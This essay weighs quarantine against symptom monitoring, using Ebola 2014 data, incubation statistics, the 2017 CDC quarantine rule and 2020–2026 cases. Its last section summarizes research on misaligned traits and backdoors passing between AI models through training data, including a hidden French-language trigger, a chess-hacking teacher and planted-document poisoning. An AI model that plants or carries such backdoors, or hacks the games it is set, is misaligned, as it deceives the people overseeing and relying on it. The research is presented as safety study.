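The Maine ruling and Judge Chin's dissent in the Connecticut case both relied on the claim that daily checks would find a sick traveler before that person infected anyone else. The United States acted on that claim from November 2014 to December 2015. Health departments monitored almost everyone who arrived from the countries with Ebola, and CDC advised no limits on travel or work for the great majority of them.

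### Thirty thousand people under monitoring

Federal officials screened the travelers at five airports, assigned each a risk category, and sent their contact details to the health department where they would stay. Travelers left the airport with a mobile phone and a kit for checking and reporting symptoms. *Monitoring of Persons with Risk for Exposure to Ebola Virus*, by Kabore, Desamu-Thorpe and colleagues, gives the final count.

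| Group | People | Type of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| High or some risk, mostly health workers back from West Africa | 442 | Direct active |
| Low-risk travelers | 28,759 | Active |
| Low-risk health workers who had treated patients in the United States | 598 | Direct active |
| Total | 29,789 | |

The rows add up to ten more than the total because ten people changed category. Nobody in any category developed Ebola. In the "low risk" and "some risk" categories, 796 people reported symptoms. Doctors tested 104 of them, and all tested negative. Nobody in the "high risk" category reported symptoms that fit the disease.

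More than 99 percent of those monitored completed the 21 days without a gap of over 48 hours. Early on, however, many travelers were hard to reach. *Monitoring of Persons with Risk for Exposure to Ebola Virus Disease* reports that health departments could not reach 23 of the new arrivals in a typical week of November 2014, though by February the figure was below one. The 48-hour standard is lenient for a system meant to catch symptoms quickly, since a traveler could be out of contact for nearly two days and still count as fully monitored.

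The results are strong evidence that confining all these people would have prevented no infections, but much weaker evidence that monitoring works, because there were no cases to detect. They also limit how common infection could have been. When none of *n* people has a condition, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 divided by *n*. That gives 1 in 10,000 for the whole group, but only about 1 in 150 for the 442 people at high or some risk, the group most relevant to a nurse like Kaci Hickox.

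One American patient came close to testing the method. Craig Spencer, the Doctors Without Borders volunteer who fell ill in New York in October 2014, was taking his own temperature twice a day. On his sixth day at home it rose. He called the organization, and city officials promptly isolated him, according to Gatter. Nobody caught the virus from him, although he had been riding the subway. Self-monitoring worked in his case even though it is a weaker safeguard than direct active monitoring, but Spencer was a physician who knew the disease well.

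Monitoring cost little per person. *Quantifying the Risk and Cost of Active Monitoring for Infectious Diseases* (Reich, Lessler and colleagues, 2018) reports that New York City spent $1.9 million on monitoring 5,379 people, some of whom it counted more than once. The paper puts the cost at $10 to $20 per person per day. At that rate, 21 days of monitoring for everyone in the national program would have cost $6 million to $13 million. False alarms added to the cost, because ruling out Ebola in a hospital cost one New York institution $10,000 to $30,000 per patient. Responding to Spencer's illness alone cost the city $4.3 million.

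### The people confined and the volunteers lost

Nobody kept national statistics on quarantine, as NBC Bay Area noted in its coverage of a joint report by the ACLU and Yale. According to the report, states quarantined at least 273 people without symptoms or pressured them into quarantining themselves, a figure Gatter cites. The true number is probably higher, since many arrangements were informal and states were secretive about them.

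The policies also affected people who had not yet left for West Africa. Doctors Without Borders shortened its deployments by three weeks to leave room for a possible quarantine. Another medical aid organization lost a quarter of its volunteers. Gatter points out that this happened in early November 2014, when the epidemic had infected 13,241 people, a number that would more than double. He accepts that nobody can know how many later infections more volunteers would have prevented.

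The drop in volunteers is hard to attribute to quarantine alone, because Spencer's illness had just shown potential volunteers how dangerous the work was. The shorter deployments are clearer evidence of quarantine's effect, since a doctor with nine weeks of leave who must reserve three for quarantine has only six left for patients. If the lost time lets the epidemic grow, more infected people will travel, and the quarantine may add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

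### When watching for symptoms is enough

The choice between monitoring and quarantine depends largely on how much a disease spreads before its symptoms appear. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) expressed this as a condition in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. Let R0 be the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. Let θ be the share of those infections that come from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If officials isolate every patient perfectly at the first symptom, each patient still infects R0 × θ others. The outbreak dies out if that number is below 1, so θ must be below 1/R0.

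A median estimate of R0 for Ebola is 1.83, so isolating the sick would stop an outbreak even if 54 percent of transmission happened before symptoms. The real share is close to zero. For smallpox, Fraser and colleagues give an R0 of 4 to 10, which lowers the tolerable share to between 10 and 25 percent, and they estimate that up to 20 percent of transmission happens before the rash. Isolating smallpox patients might therefore fail to stop an outbreak.

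No health department isolates people perfectly or instantly. In the model, a delay increases θ, because infecting a neighbor while waiting for an ambulance does the same harm as infecting one before feeling ill. Monitoring keeps that delay short. The same reasoning supports Dexter's concern about the hours between first symptom and isolation, but it also implies a wide margin for delay with Ebola.

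Hickox's treatment in New Jersey and Maine prompted a more detailed comparison of quarantine and monitoring. Corey Peak told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2017) that he and his colleagues had noticed how little evidence officials had for choosing between the two. *Comparing nonpharmaceutical interventions for containing emerging epidemics* (Peak, Childs and colleagues, 2017) simulated outbreaks of seven diseases. In the main scenario, officials traced 90 percent of contacts, isolation cut transmission by 90 percent, and finding a contact or noticing symptoms took about half a day.

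Under those conditions, either measure could control Ebola or MERS, a coronavirus respiratory disease. Only quarantine could control hepatitis A, and neither was enough for whooping cough. Quarantine added a relatively large amount to monitoring for smallpox and influenza, but little for Ebola. The Ebola result held even though the simulation left little time to isolate patients, who typically became infectious about eight hours after their first symptoms and were most infectious soon afterward.

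The result depends on a health system that can respond within hours. Peak noted that officials preferred quarantine in West Africa, where staff and equipment were scarce, while the United States could rely on monitoring.

For COVID-19, how closely monitoring matched quarantine in the model depended on when people became infectious. Peak, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Impact of Individual Quarantine vs. Active Monitoring of Contacts*, ran the model early in the pandemic, when researchers disagreed about the average gap between the start of one patient's symptoms and the start of symptoms in the people they infected. With a gap of 7.5 days, people became infectious about half a day after their symptoms began, and each case led to 0.54 others under monitoring and 0.49 under quarantine. With a gap of 4.8 days, people became infectious most of a day before their symptoms began. Each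 case then led to 0.57 others under quarantine but 1.55 under monitoring, enough for the outbreak to grow.

These models predict whether an outbreak will die out, but it can infect several people before it does. A state deciding whether to confine one nurse may want to prevent even a single infection. For that purpose, the 2020 paper has a more useful measure, the number of people officials must quarantine to prevent one infection that monitoring would have allowed. This number equals 1/(*p* × *D*), where *p* is the share of confined people who are infected and *D* is the number of extra infections each infected person would cause under monitoring. With 5 percent of contacts infected, it is 468 for the slower version of COVID-19 and about 22 for the faster version.

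Neither paper gives this number for returning health workers, but a rough range is easy to calculate. Reich and colleagues estimate that 1 in 1,000 people in the "high" and "some" risk categories would develop Ebola, and 1 in 10,000 in the "low" category. In the worst case, where monitoring did nothing and each infected traveler infected four people (their upper figure), officials would have to quarantine 250 health workers to prevent one infection. If monitoring worked as well as it did against the slower version of COVID-19, they would have to quarantine about 23,000. For low-risk travelers like the Mensah-Sieh family, both numbers would be ten times as high.

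A state could perhaps defend confining 250 people for three weeks to prevent one case of a disease that often kills, but it would struggle to defend confining 23,000. The estimate of 1 in 1,000 is uncertain because it rests on only four American cases and partly extrapolated numbers of people monitored, but it would have to be far too low for confining 23,000 people to be justified.

### Reasoning from smallpox to Ebola

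Judge Covello upheld Connecticut's quarantines partly because a healthy traveler might develop symptoms and infect others before officials could isolate them. Gatter thinks this is wrong, and not only because of differences in how smallpox, cholera and yellow fever spread. Only Ebola's later "wet" symptoms release body fluids. In a review of published cases, "dry" symptoms such as fever appeared an average of six days earlier. Gatter argues that fever therefore gives officials time to act, so confining people who have no symptoms is arbitrary. He blames CDC as well as the courts, because CDC listed all the symptoms together in its public explanations and said only that Ebola spreads once they begin.

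The six-day average comes from only a dozen case accounts, and some warnings could be much shorter. Gatter has broader evidence that fever alone is harmless. Among more than 31,000 infections since 1976, he found no account of anyone catching Ebola from a handshake, a cough or a sneeze. That is a good answer to Dexter's worry about handshakes, although investigators did not establish the source of every infection. Gatter mentions one exception from 1976, in which the only contact investigators could find took place 48 hours before the other person's symptoms began, but he suspects they made a mistake.

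The judges' reliance on a smallpox ruling is partly defensible. They were deciding whether earlier law had clearly forbidden the quarantines, and such a ruling can help answer that even if Ebola spreads differently. But Covello also found the quarantines reasonable, and their reasonableness depends partly on how Ebola spreads.

Most smallpox transmission, like most Ebola transmission, follows the first symptoms, so timing separates the two diseases less clearly than Gatter's argument might suggest. They differ more in how many people each patient infects. Peak and colleagues used an R0 of about 4.75 for smallpox, more than twice their figure for Ebola, so a late response to smallpox does much more damage. Ellen Siegel's doctors in 1963 therefore had a better reason than Connecticut's officials to prefer confinement to daily checks.

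### Where the 21 days come from

Haas (2014), in *On the Quarantine Period for Ebola Virus*, could not find a systematic justification for the usual 21-day limit on an Ebola quarantine. He suggests that it came from early outbreaks in Zaire and Uganda, where 21 days was the longest incubation period observed. The statistical curves that researchers fit to incubation periods have no maximum, so no quarantine can reduce the risk to zero. Haas estimated that between 0.2 and 12 percent of infected people would fall ill after day 21, depending on the data and the curve.

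That range probably exaggerates the uncertainty. Its two ends match studies that assumed an exponential curve, which is mathematically convenient but makes the first day after infection the most likely time to fall ill. Symptoms on the first day are rare. World Health Organization researchers fitted a more realistic curve to the organization's data on 4,010 West African cases and estimated that about 5 percent of patients fall ill after day 21. Reich and colleagues found nearly the same figure using 145 cases in Guinea, with half of the patients ill by day 8.9 and 95 percent by day 20.3.

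Some of the longest incubation periods may also be errors. *Ebola virus and Sudan virus infection in humans*, a 2026 review, mentions reports of incubation lasting several weeks but warns that researchers often cannot confirm when someone was infected. A patient who seems to have incubated the virus for a month may have caught it later than assumed, from someone whose illness nobody noticed.

Haas argued that officials should weigh the burden of each additional day of quarantine against the risk of releasing someone too early, but he did not recommend a longer quarantine. Reich and colleagues made this comparison for monitoring and found that the best length was about 21 days for people at low risk and 31 days for those at some or high risk. Their calculation allowed for up to four further infections from each missed case. Ten more days of telephone calls and temperature checks cost a city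 perhaps $200 per person, whereas ten more days of confinement deprive someone of liberty and possibly wages. The small risk after day 21 is therefore a much better argument for longer monitoring than for longer quarantine.

### What each healthy day is worth

How much the risk falls while someone stays well is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance of infection at the start and *F*(*t*) the share of infected people who fall ill by day *t*. The chance that someone is infected and still healthy on day *t* is *p*(1 − *F*(*t*)). The chance that they are healthy for any reason is 1 − *pF*(*t*). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a person who is still healthy is infected:

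*p*(1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *pF*(*t*))

Suppose that 10,000 travelers each have a 1 percent chance of infection and that 100 of them are infected. If 80 of those fall ill by day 14, the other 20 are among the 9,920 travelers who still feel well. Each of these travelers now has about a 0.2 percent chance of being infected, down from 1 percent.

The 1 percent is an illustration, but the 80 percent is realistic, because a curve through Reich and colleagues' two figures reaches about 80 percent on day 14. The table combines their incubation estimates with four starting risks. The first two risks are also theirs, and the last is close to the infection rate among the Kenyan contacts in October 2026.

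| Chance of infection at the start | Still healthy on day 9 (50% of cases ill) | Day 14 (80%) | Day 20 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (low risk) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (some or high risk) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 (illustration) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 in 100 (Kenyan contacts) | 1 in 32 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 310 |

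When Judge LaVerdiere ruled on October 31, Hickox was 11 days past her last contact with patients. On these figures, her chance of being infected had fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Even that is probably too high, because she had worked with patients for weeks, and an infection from earlier in that period would have had longer to cause symptoms.

Maine had emphasized in its affidavit that symptoms were most likely in the second week, which is compatible with the table. Most patients fall ill between 6 and 11 days after infection, according to *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)*, so the chance of falling ill on a particular day rises at first and then declines, while the total remaining risk falls throughout. Officials can use the daily chance to decide when to check most carefully, and the total remaining risk to judge whether they still have a good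 reason to confine someone.

A fixed 21-day order doesn't account for this decline. Connecticut still had police outside the Mensah-Siehs' house on day 14, when each of them had a risk of about 1 in 50,000 on these figures. An order that officials had to justify again after a week or two would account for it. Such an order would also suit a contact of a known patient better than one rule for all travelers would. In the Kenyan example, someone still healthy on day 14 had a higher chance of infection than Hickox ever did.

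The current American rule for travelers from Congo also treats everyone alike, even though James reports that CDC considers the risk to the American public low. Geo News' *US says Americans returning from Congo must wait 21 days, citing Ebola* (2026) mentions possible exceptions only for humanitarian or law-enforcement reasons. Waiting the required 21 days reduces each traveler's risk about twentyfold, but a starting risk of 1 in 10,000 is already tiny. That starting figure comes from the 2014 epidemic and may be different today.

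### Why an early negative test settles little

Hickox had two negative blood tests within about 27 hours of landing, but they did not end her confinement. The standard test looks for the virus's genetic material in blood. During incubation there is usually too little to find, because the virus begins to multiply in the blood at about the time the fever starts. Even then it can take up to three days to reach a detectable level, so doctors repeat a negative test if the symptoms are very recent. This delay may be why New Jersey's epidemiologist recommended 72 more hours of observation after the first result.

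The updating formula also gives the chance that someone who tests negative is infected, if the test's sensitivity replaces *F*(*t*). A test with 90 percent sensitivity would reduce a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A test that detects almost no infections during incubation leaves the risk at about 1 in 1,000, even if a laboratory repeats it many times that day. The same calculation applies to tests on AI models, where sensitivity is much harder to measure.

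A negative Ebola test is more useful once someone has had symptoms for several days, because it can then rule out Ebola as the cause, though not the possibility that the person will become ill later. Hickox's tests were therefore weak evidence for releasing her on Saturday, and would also have been weak evidence against monitoring her for the rest of the 21 days.

Blood tests can also reveal infections that never cause illness. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)* describes a study of 24 people who had close contact with patients but no symptoms. Eleven of them had developed antibodies to the virus. For these 11, no number of healthy days would rule out infection. But according to the CDC they cannot pass on the virus, so the *p* that matters for quarantine is the chance of an infection that will cause illness.

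## Federal quarantine rules since 2017 and their use in COVID-19

In 2014, CDC advised on Ebola but left quarantine orders to the states. It had the power to issue its own, but Misrahi writes in *The CDC's Communicable Disease Regulations* that its regulations then contained little about the procedure. CDC set out the procedure in a rule published in January 2017. It has since confined healthy people on two notable occasions, when it evacuated Americans from Wuhan in 2020 and from a cruise ship in 2026.

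### Whom the federal government may stop

The federal quarantine power comes from section 264 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It covers only diseases the president has listed by executive order, including Ebola, smallpox, plague, measles and new strains of influenza that could cause a pandemic. The legal test depends on whether the person is arriving from abroad or is already in the country.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health Measures at U.S. Ports*, CDC can detain a person arriving in the United States if it has only "reason to believe" that the person has a listed disease or "has been exposed to" one. The statute itself sets no test for arrivals.

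Section 264(d) is stricter about people already in the country. Officials must reasonably believe that the person is infected with a disease in a "qualifying stage". The person must also be about to cross a state line, or be likely to infect someone who will. Until 2002, only the communicable stage qualified, so the provision did not cover someone who was incubating Ebola but not yet infectious. Congress then added the precommunicable stage, but only for diseases likely to cause a public health emergency if they spread.

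That last condition excludes very little. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interstate Quarantine* defines a public health emergency to include any outbreak that CDC's director considers highly likely to cause death or serious illness if not controlled. An outbreak also counts if someone has notified the World Health Organization that it may be an international emergency.

### How exposure stands in for infection

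Under the 2017 rule, a person can be "reasonably believed to be infected" without direct evidence of infection. An officer needs "specific articulable facts" from which to infer that the person has been exposed, for example through contact with a patient, a patient's body fluids or a contaminated environment, and as a result "is or may be harboring in the body the infectious agent". A rule that required evidence of infection would prevent almost any quarantine, because a person who feels well usually shows none.

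Officials need specific facts about the exposure, but the words "may be" mean that infection only has to be possible. The rule sets no minimum probability, so a nurse with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having Ebola could be "reasonably believed to be infected." The wording also resembles the Supreme Court's test for a brief police stop, which requires less than probable cause, but a quarantine can last for weeks.

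The precommunicable stage begins at a person's "earliest opportunity for exposure". It ends when the person becomes infectious or, if that never happens, on the last date when they could reasonably be expected to become so. Someone who never caught Ebola can therefore be in its precommunicable stage for 21 days. Judge Dooling had relied on the same idea in Ellen Siegel's case.

Kaci Hickox, who had just been treating Ebola patients, would easily have met this definition. It is less clear whether the Mensah-Sieh family would have, since they had no known exposure. If a stay in an affected country is enough, the requirement for specific facts excludes almost no one who has been there.

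The rule also arguably goes beyond section 264(d). The statute provides for "apprehension and examination", and then for detention if the examination finds the person infected. The rule lets CDC quarantine someone whose results are "inconclusive or unavailable", which is medically sensible because tests detect little during incubation. In 2021 the Supreme Court read another part of section 264 narrowly when it blocked CDC's pandemic ban on evictions, and a court might read section 264(d) narrowly too. The discrepancy matters less for people arriving from abroad, because section 264 treats them separately.

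### Safeguards after confinement

The 2017 rule gives the same sequence of reviews to arrivals and to people already in the country.

| Step | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written order with the factual basis for it | CDC must serve it within 72 hours of taking the person into custody | CDC's director or a delegate |
| Reassessment of the records and of less restrictive alternatives | Within 72 hours of serving the order | An official other than the one who issued it |
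| Medical review, if the person asks for one | "As soon as practicable", but only after the reassessment | A medical reviewer, who makes a recommendation |
| Decision on the reviewer's report | Promptly after considering the report | An official other than the one who issued the original order |
| Court review, if the person sues | None in the rule | A federal judge |

Under the two 72-hour limits, a person may wait six days, nearly half of a 14-day quarantine, before they can request a medical review. New Jersey held Hickox for about 73 hours, and a federal detainee released that quickly might have received only the written order.

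At the medical review, the person can see the relevant records, submit evidence and bring a lawyer, relative or doctor. The reviewer considers whether CDC reasonably believes the person is infected. Under part 70, which covers interstate travel, CDC can meet this standard with evidence of exposure and possible infection. The reviewer must also report on whether a less restrictive measure would protect the public. This second question is more useful to many healthy people, because they can concede the exposure and still argue for monitoring at home.

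CDC appoints a medical professional and a lawyer for people who cannot pay, defined as those with a family income below twice the federal poverty guideline or, if they have no income, very little in savings. Both representatives and the reviewer may be CDC employees, so a CDC lawyer could in principle have to argue to a CDC doctor that the agency had made a mistake.

The rule preserves existing rights to judicial review but does not provide a hearing. The detained person has to start a case, usually by petitioning for habeas corpus, as Siegel's daughter did. Maine's statute requires the state to start the case instead.

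CDC must arrange food, accommodation, medical treatment and a means of communication for people it quarantines. It may pay for their medical care but is not required to. The rule does not cover lost wages, though the agency's 2014 guidance had asked states to do so. Anyone who breaks a federal order faces up to a $100,000 fine and a year in jail, and the maximum fine is higher if someone dies as a result.

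### The objection that CDC reviews itself

CDC published a draft of the rule in August 2016 and received 15,800 comments, according to its *Final Rule for Control of Communicable Diseases*. One proposal would have let the agency make agreements with people about their own quarantine. Critics doubted that someone facing detention could freely consent, and CDC (2017) withdrew the provision.

Commenters objected mainly that nobody outside the government would examine an order unless the detained person went to court, and they wanted an independent decision-maker. The official who reassesses an order works for the agency that issued it. The agency also chooses the medical reviewer and makes the decision after receiving the reviewer's findings.

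CDC answered that the official who issued an order could not take part in reviewing it, and that people could still challenge orders in federal court. It also promised, in *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017), to "seek to use the least restrictive means necessary". But that promise appears in the rule's introduction, and the binding text requires officials to consider less restrictive alternatives and decide whether they would be adequate, without explicitly requiring them to choose one.

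Separating the two officials guards against one person's stubbornness, but not against pressure on the whole agency. If a governor or cabinet secretary wants someone confined for political reasons, as the Connecticut plaintiffs alleged, a second official in the same department may feel the same pressure. Court review is a better safeguard in principle, but a short quarantine may end before a judge can rule.

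### The evacuees from Wuhan

The first major use of the rule came three years later. On January 29, 2020, a chartered plane brought 195 Americans from Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 was first identified, to March Air Reserve Base in California. They stayed voluntarily at first. When one tried to leave, the county health officer ordered that person to remain. On January 31, CDC issued quarantine orders for the whole group, lasting 14 days from their departure from Wuhan. Passengers on further flights received similar orders in February.

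CDC did not have to show that each evacuee had met a patient. All of them had recently stayed in a city with a large outbreak. This was stronger evidence of exposure than a stay in Liberia in 2014, because a respiratory virus can pass between strangers who never learn of the contact. Ebola is much less likely to spread this way.

About 800 people came from Wuhan on these flights, and officials found three infections among them, or roughly 0.4 percent. Peak and colleagues' formula from the same year gives a rough estimate of the quarantine's benefit. If the virus usually spread before symptoms, officials would have to quarantine about 290 people at that infection rate to prevent one infection that monitoring would have allowed. If it usually spread after symptoms began, they would have to quarantine about 6,200. Nobody yet knew which was true, and that uncertainty made two weeks on a military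 base easier to defend than Connecticut's quarantines in 2014, when officials had no such doubt about Ebola.

### Quarantine for every traveler

By spring 2020, several states were quarantining people who had not come from any particular outbreak. Maine required almost everyone who entered the state, including returning residents, to quarantine for 14 days. Campground owners and would-be visitors sued in *Bayley's Campground v. Mills*, arguing that the order violated the right to travel between states.

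Judge Lance Walker refused to suspend the order in May 2020. He did not read *Jacobson* as permitting almost any emergency measure, and he considered strict scrutiny, the narrow-tailoring test that Judge Chin favored in the Connecticut case. But he was not convinced that a milder measure would have worked. The First Circuit affirmed in January 2021, concluding that the challengers were unlikely to succeed even under strict scrutiny, given what the state knew about the virus and how few tests it had when it acted.

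In *Carmichael v. Ige*, Judge Jill Otake refused in July 2020 to block a similar 14-day quarantine in Hawaii. She relied on *Jacobson* and found that the quarantine had a real connection to controlling the epidemic. It also applied to both residents and visitors, and it burdened travel to Hawaii without forbidding it.

Neither court required any sign that a particular traveler had been exposed, so both allowed a broader policy than Connecticut's, which targeted people from countries with widespread Ebola. But both rulings came early in the litigation, when the courts were deciding whether the challengers would probably win, and they depended on facts specific to COVID-19. People who felt well were spreading the disease, and officials could not tell which travelers had been exposed. With Ebola, a few questions about a traveler's work and contacts would usually identify the people at greatest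 risk.

The burden was also lighter because travelers could generally stay in their own homes or lodgings. Both states later let travelers avoid quarantine with a recent negative test, an option that would have been little use for Ebola.

### A New York rule that no court finally judged

A New York pandemic regulation let the state health commissioner order isolation or quarantine, at home or elsewhere, for anyone the commissioner considered appropriate, without requiring proof that the person had been exposed. State senator George Borrello, other legislators and a citizens' group sued in *Borrello v. Hochul*, arguing that the health department had taken a power that belonged to the legislature.

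Justice Ronald Ploetz agreed in July 2022 and struck the regulation down. New York's statute on confining people with contagious diseases already gave a judge a role, and he found that the department could not replace it with its own procedure. Like the 1895 ruling on Brooklyn's deliverymen, his decision depended on what the legislature had authorized.

An appeals court reversed the judge's decision in November 2023 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The legislators had not lost their right to vote on a bill, and nobody in the case had been quarantined under the regulation. The state's highest court declined to take the case. As in Connecticut, the court ruled on standing without examining the policy itself, so the reversal did not establish that New York may quarantine people without evidence of exposure.

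### The hantavirus orders of 2026

The 2017 rule faced a much harder test in May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes hantavirus on the cruise ship *MV Hondius* killed three people. Hantaviruses usually spread through rodent droppings, but the Andes virus can occasionally pass between people. The government flew 18 American passengers to the National Quarantine Unit in Nebraska and told them their stay was voluntary. On May 18, it issued a legal order requiring Angela Perryman, who had planned to leave for Florida, to stay. NPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026) describes this as the second time in about fifty years that the federal government had imposed a mandatory quarantine.

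Perryman said she had only passing contact with one passenger who fell ill. She had no symptoms, and Inside Medicine's *Breaking News* reported that she tested negative for the virus and for antibodies to it. She resembled the healthy ship passenger in *Jacobson*, but hantavirus justifies detention less strongly than cholera does, because this strain generally requires prolonged close contact to spread. The executive order's list does not name hantavirus, although it includes broader categories of disease and lets the health secretary decide which diseases fit them.

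Lawyers disagreed about the first order. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor who helped shape the current regulations, told NPR that the evidence for CDC was "very strong", because Perryman had clearly been exposed. James Hodge of Arizona State University thought she might have a good due process claim unless the government had more direct evidence of the risk or a reason to think she would break a home quarantine. Gostin's point supports some form of quarantine but doesn't address Hodge's question of whether it had to be in Nebraska.

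That became the main issue when CDC extended her order from May 31 to June 21, the end of the 42-day incubation period. Other passengers went home once their states accepted federal conditions, including daily in-person monitoring and round-the-clock surveillance. Florida refused and proposed one remote check a day.

Perryman asked for a medical review. The reviewer, Michael Bell of CDC, heard from two senior CDC officials and reported on June 11. As McPhillips recounts in *RFK Jr. orders passenger from hantavirus-stricken cruise to remain in quarantine*, Bell found Florida's plan "adequate to protect public health" and recommended letting her go home, provided the state took responsibility for monitoring her and had a plan for hospital care.

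Four days later, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. continued the quarantine. His order stated that he had considered the findings and that the legal requirements were still met, but it did not address the details in Bell's nine-page report. A spokeswoman said that confinement was necessary without proper monitoring by Florida, an argument Bell had examined and rejected.

In *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine*, Swenson and Stobbe (2026) report that Gostin later called the detention "an egregious violation" of Perryman's rights. This is compatible with his earlier position. Exposure may have justified the order in May, but by mid-June Perryman had been healthy for five weeks, most cases were thought to appear within three weeks, and the government's own reviewer had identified a milder measure that would work.

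Her case both supports and undermines CDC's reply to the critics of 2016. The reviewer was a CDC employee and still ruled against the agency, so fears that an insider could not be impartial were partly misplaced. But he could only make a recommendation, and an independent reviewer would have made little difference without the power to order her release. The rule required someone other than the issuing official to make the final decision. Kennedy met that requirement because CDC's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, had signed the original order, but Kennedy was Bhattacharya's superior and did not need to persuade anyone outside his department.

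The reviews also took too long to be of much use. Kennedy's decision came four weeks after the first order and six days before the quarantine was due to end. Perryman had told NPR in May that she planned to challenge her confinement but doubted it would free her any sooner. The last eight passengers left after 42 days (Associated Press, *Quarantine comes to an end*, 2026).

### Keeping people out instead

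In December 2025, CDC's *Expiration of Interim Final Rule* announced the end of a temporary COVID-19 amendment to the rules on arrivals, but the 2017 definitions and review steps were still in force in the summer of 2026. The larger change affects people the government stops before they arrive.

A separate statute, section 265, lets the government suspend entry from a country where a disease poses a serious danger. In May 2026, CDC issued an interim rule allowing it to bar noncitizens coming from countries with Ebola. KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens, Including Green Card Holders* (2026) explains that the rule applies even to lawful permanent residents. CDC justified the rule partly by the difficulty of screening travelers at every port of entry, though it had managed with screening and monitoring in 2014 and 2015.

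An entry ban requires a finding about a country, so officials do not need specific facts about a traveler's exposure. The May rule exempted American citizens, but since July they too have had to spend 21 days outside Congo before flying home. Someone waiting in a third country is not under a federal quarantine order, so CDC's reassessment after 72 hours and the medical review do not apply.

The administration also planned to send Americans exposed to Ebola to a 50-bed quarantine center at an air base in Kenya. On November 26, a Kenyan High Court judge ordered construction to stop (King, 2026, *US Ebola quarantine facility ordered to halt work amid deadly outbreak*). She ruled that Kenya's government had violated the constitution by failing to consult the public or disclose its agreements with Washington. The case protected the interests of people living near the base and did not decide what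 the United States owes the Americans it would have held there.

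## AI models with a suspect training history

The 2017 federal quarantine rule lets the CDC confine a person based on specific facts about an exposure, without direct evidence of infection. For an AI model, the corresponding facts are about its training. Experiments have shown that a model can acquire a harmful disposition from another model's output, from a few hundred planted documents, or from narrow training on harmful examples. The model may then behave normally in most conversations, or in every conversation anyone has tried. Such a model is the closest counterpart to Kaci Hickox in Maine, who had been exposed but had no symptoms.

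### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then train the student on the rest. The student may then answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal. In one of the paper's tests, which used wolves instead of cats, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent.

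Misalignment can spread the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, took a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time. They turned it into teacher models by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on small datasets full of harmful answers about medicine or sports. The teachers then answered ordinary questions, and a separate model filtered out harmful answers. Student models trained to imitate the remaining answers gave misaligned answers 57.6 percent of the time. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word gave them 71.5 percent of the time.

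A third group of students wrote their own answers, which the teacher only scored word by word. These students reached 67.2 percent without training on any text by the teacher. The choice of questions mattered more than the method. With math problems, the rates for all three groups fell to about 25 to 32 percent.

More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transmitted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5 percent of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking. Its students tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared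 with 10.9 percent for the original model.

Transfer is much weaker, and often absent, when the teacher and student come from different base models, the general models that developers adapt for particular uses. When Dubiński and colleagues used a teacher that was good at counting letters, a student from another model family scored 9.5 percent on the task, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between two model families in either direction.

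A preference can also pass between models that don't share an origin, though less often. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted the students that showed a stronger preference than every control. The share was 97 percent when teacher and student were the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points, and 14 percent when they had different architectures, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

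Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a small model by training all its weights. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, but Askin and colleagues cite two experiments in which it survived paraphrasing.

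In the wolf test, the student's preference almost disappeared when Nief and colleagues removed the standing instructions that had accompanied its training. This fragility is less reassuring than it seems, because a student can appear free of the trait under one set of instructions and show it under another.

These results would support sorting models into risk categories like those the CDC used for Ebola. A student model that shares a base model with a misaligned teacher belongs in or near the highest risk category, and one from an unrelated family belongs in a category like "low (but not zero)".

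### Planted documents

A model can also pick up a backdoor from documents that someone has planted in its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Each planted document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

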